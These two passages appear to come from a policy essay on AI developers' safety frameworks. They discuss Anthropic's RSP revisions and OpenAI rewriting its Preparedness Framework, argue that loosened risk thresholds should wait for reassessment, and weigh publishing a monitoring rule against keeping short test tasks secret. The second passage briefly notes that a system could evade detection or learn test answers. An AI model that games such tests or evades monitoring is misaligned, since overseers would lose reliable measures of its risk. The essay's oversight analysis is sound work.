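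Developers can also change their published rules. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, then revised it four times by July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared a critical threshold. Such changes can make rules stricter, and a company should be free to tighten a trigger immediately. But a looser threshold should take effect only after the next full reassessment, so that a company can't raise the threshold to avoid a reassessment it expects.

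Publishing the rule could help someone avoid detection, but only a little, because a single account barely affects an average over thousands of sessions. Publishing the tasks in the short tests is riskier, because a learning system could pick up the answers from its users or the web. The company should therefore publish the rule but keep the tasks secret.
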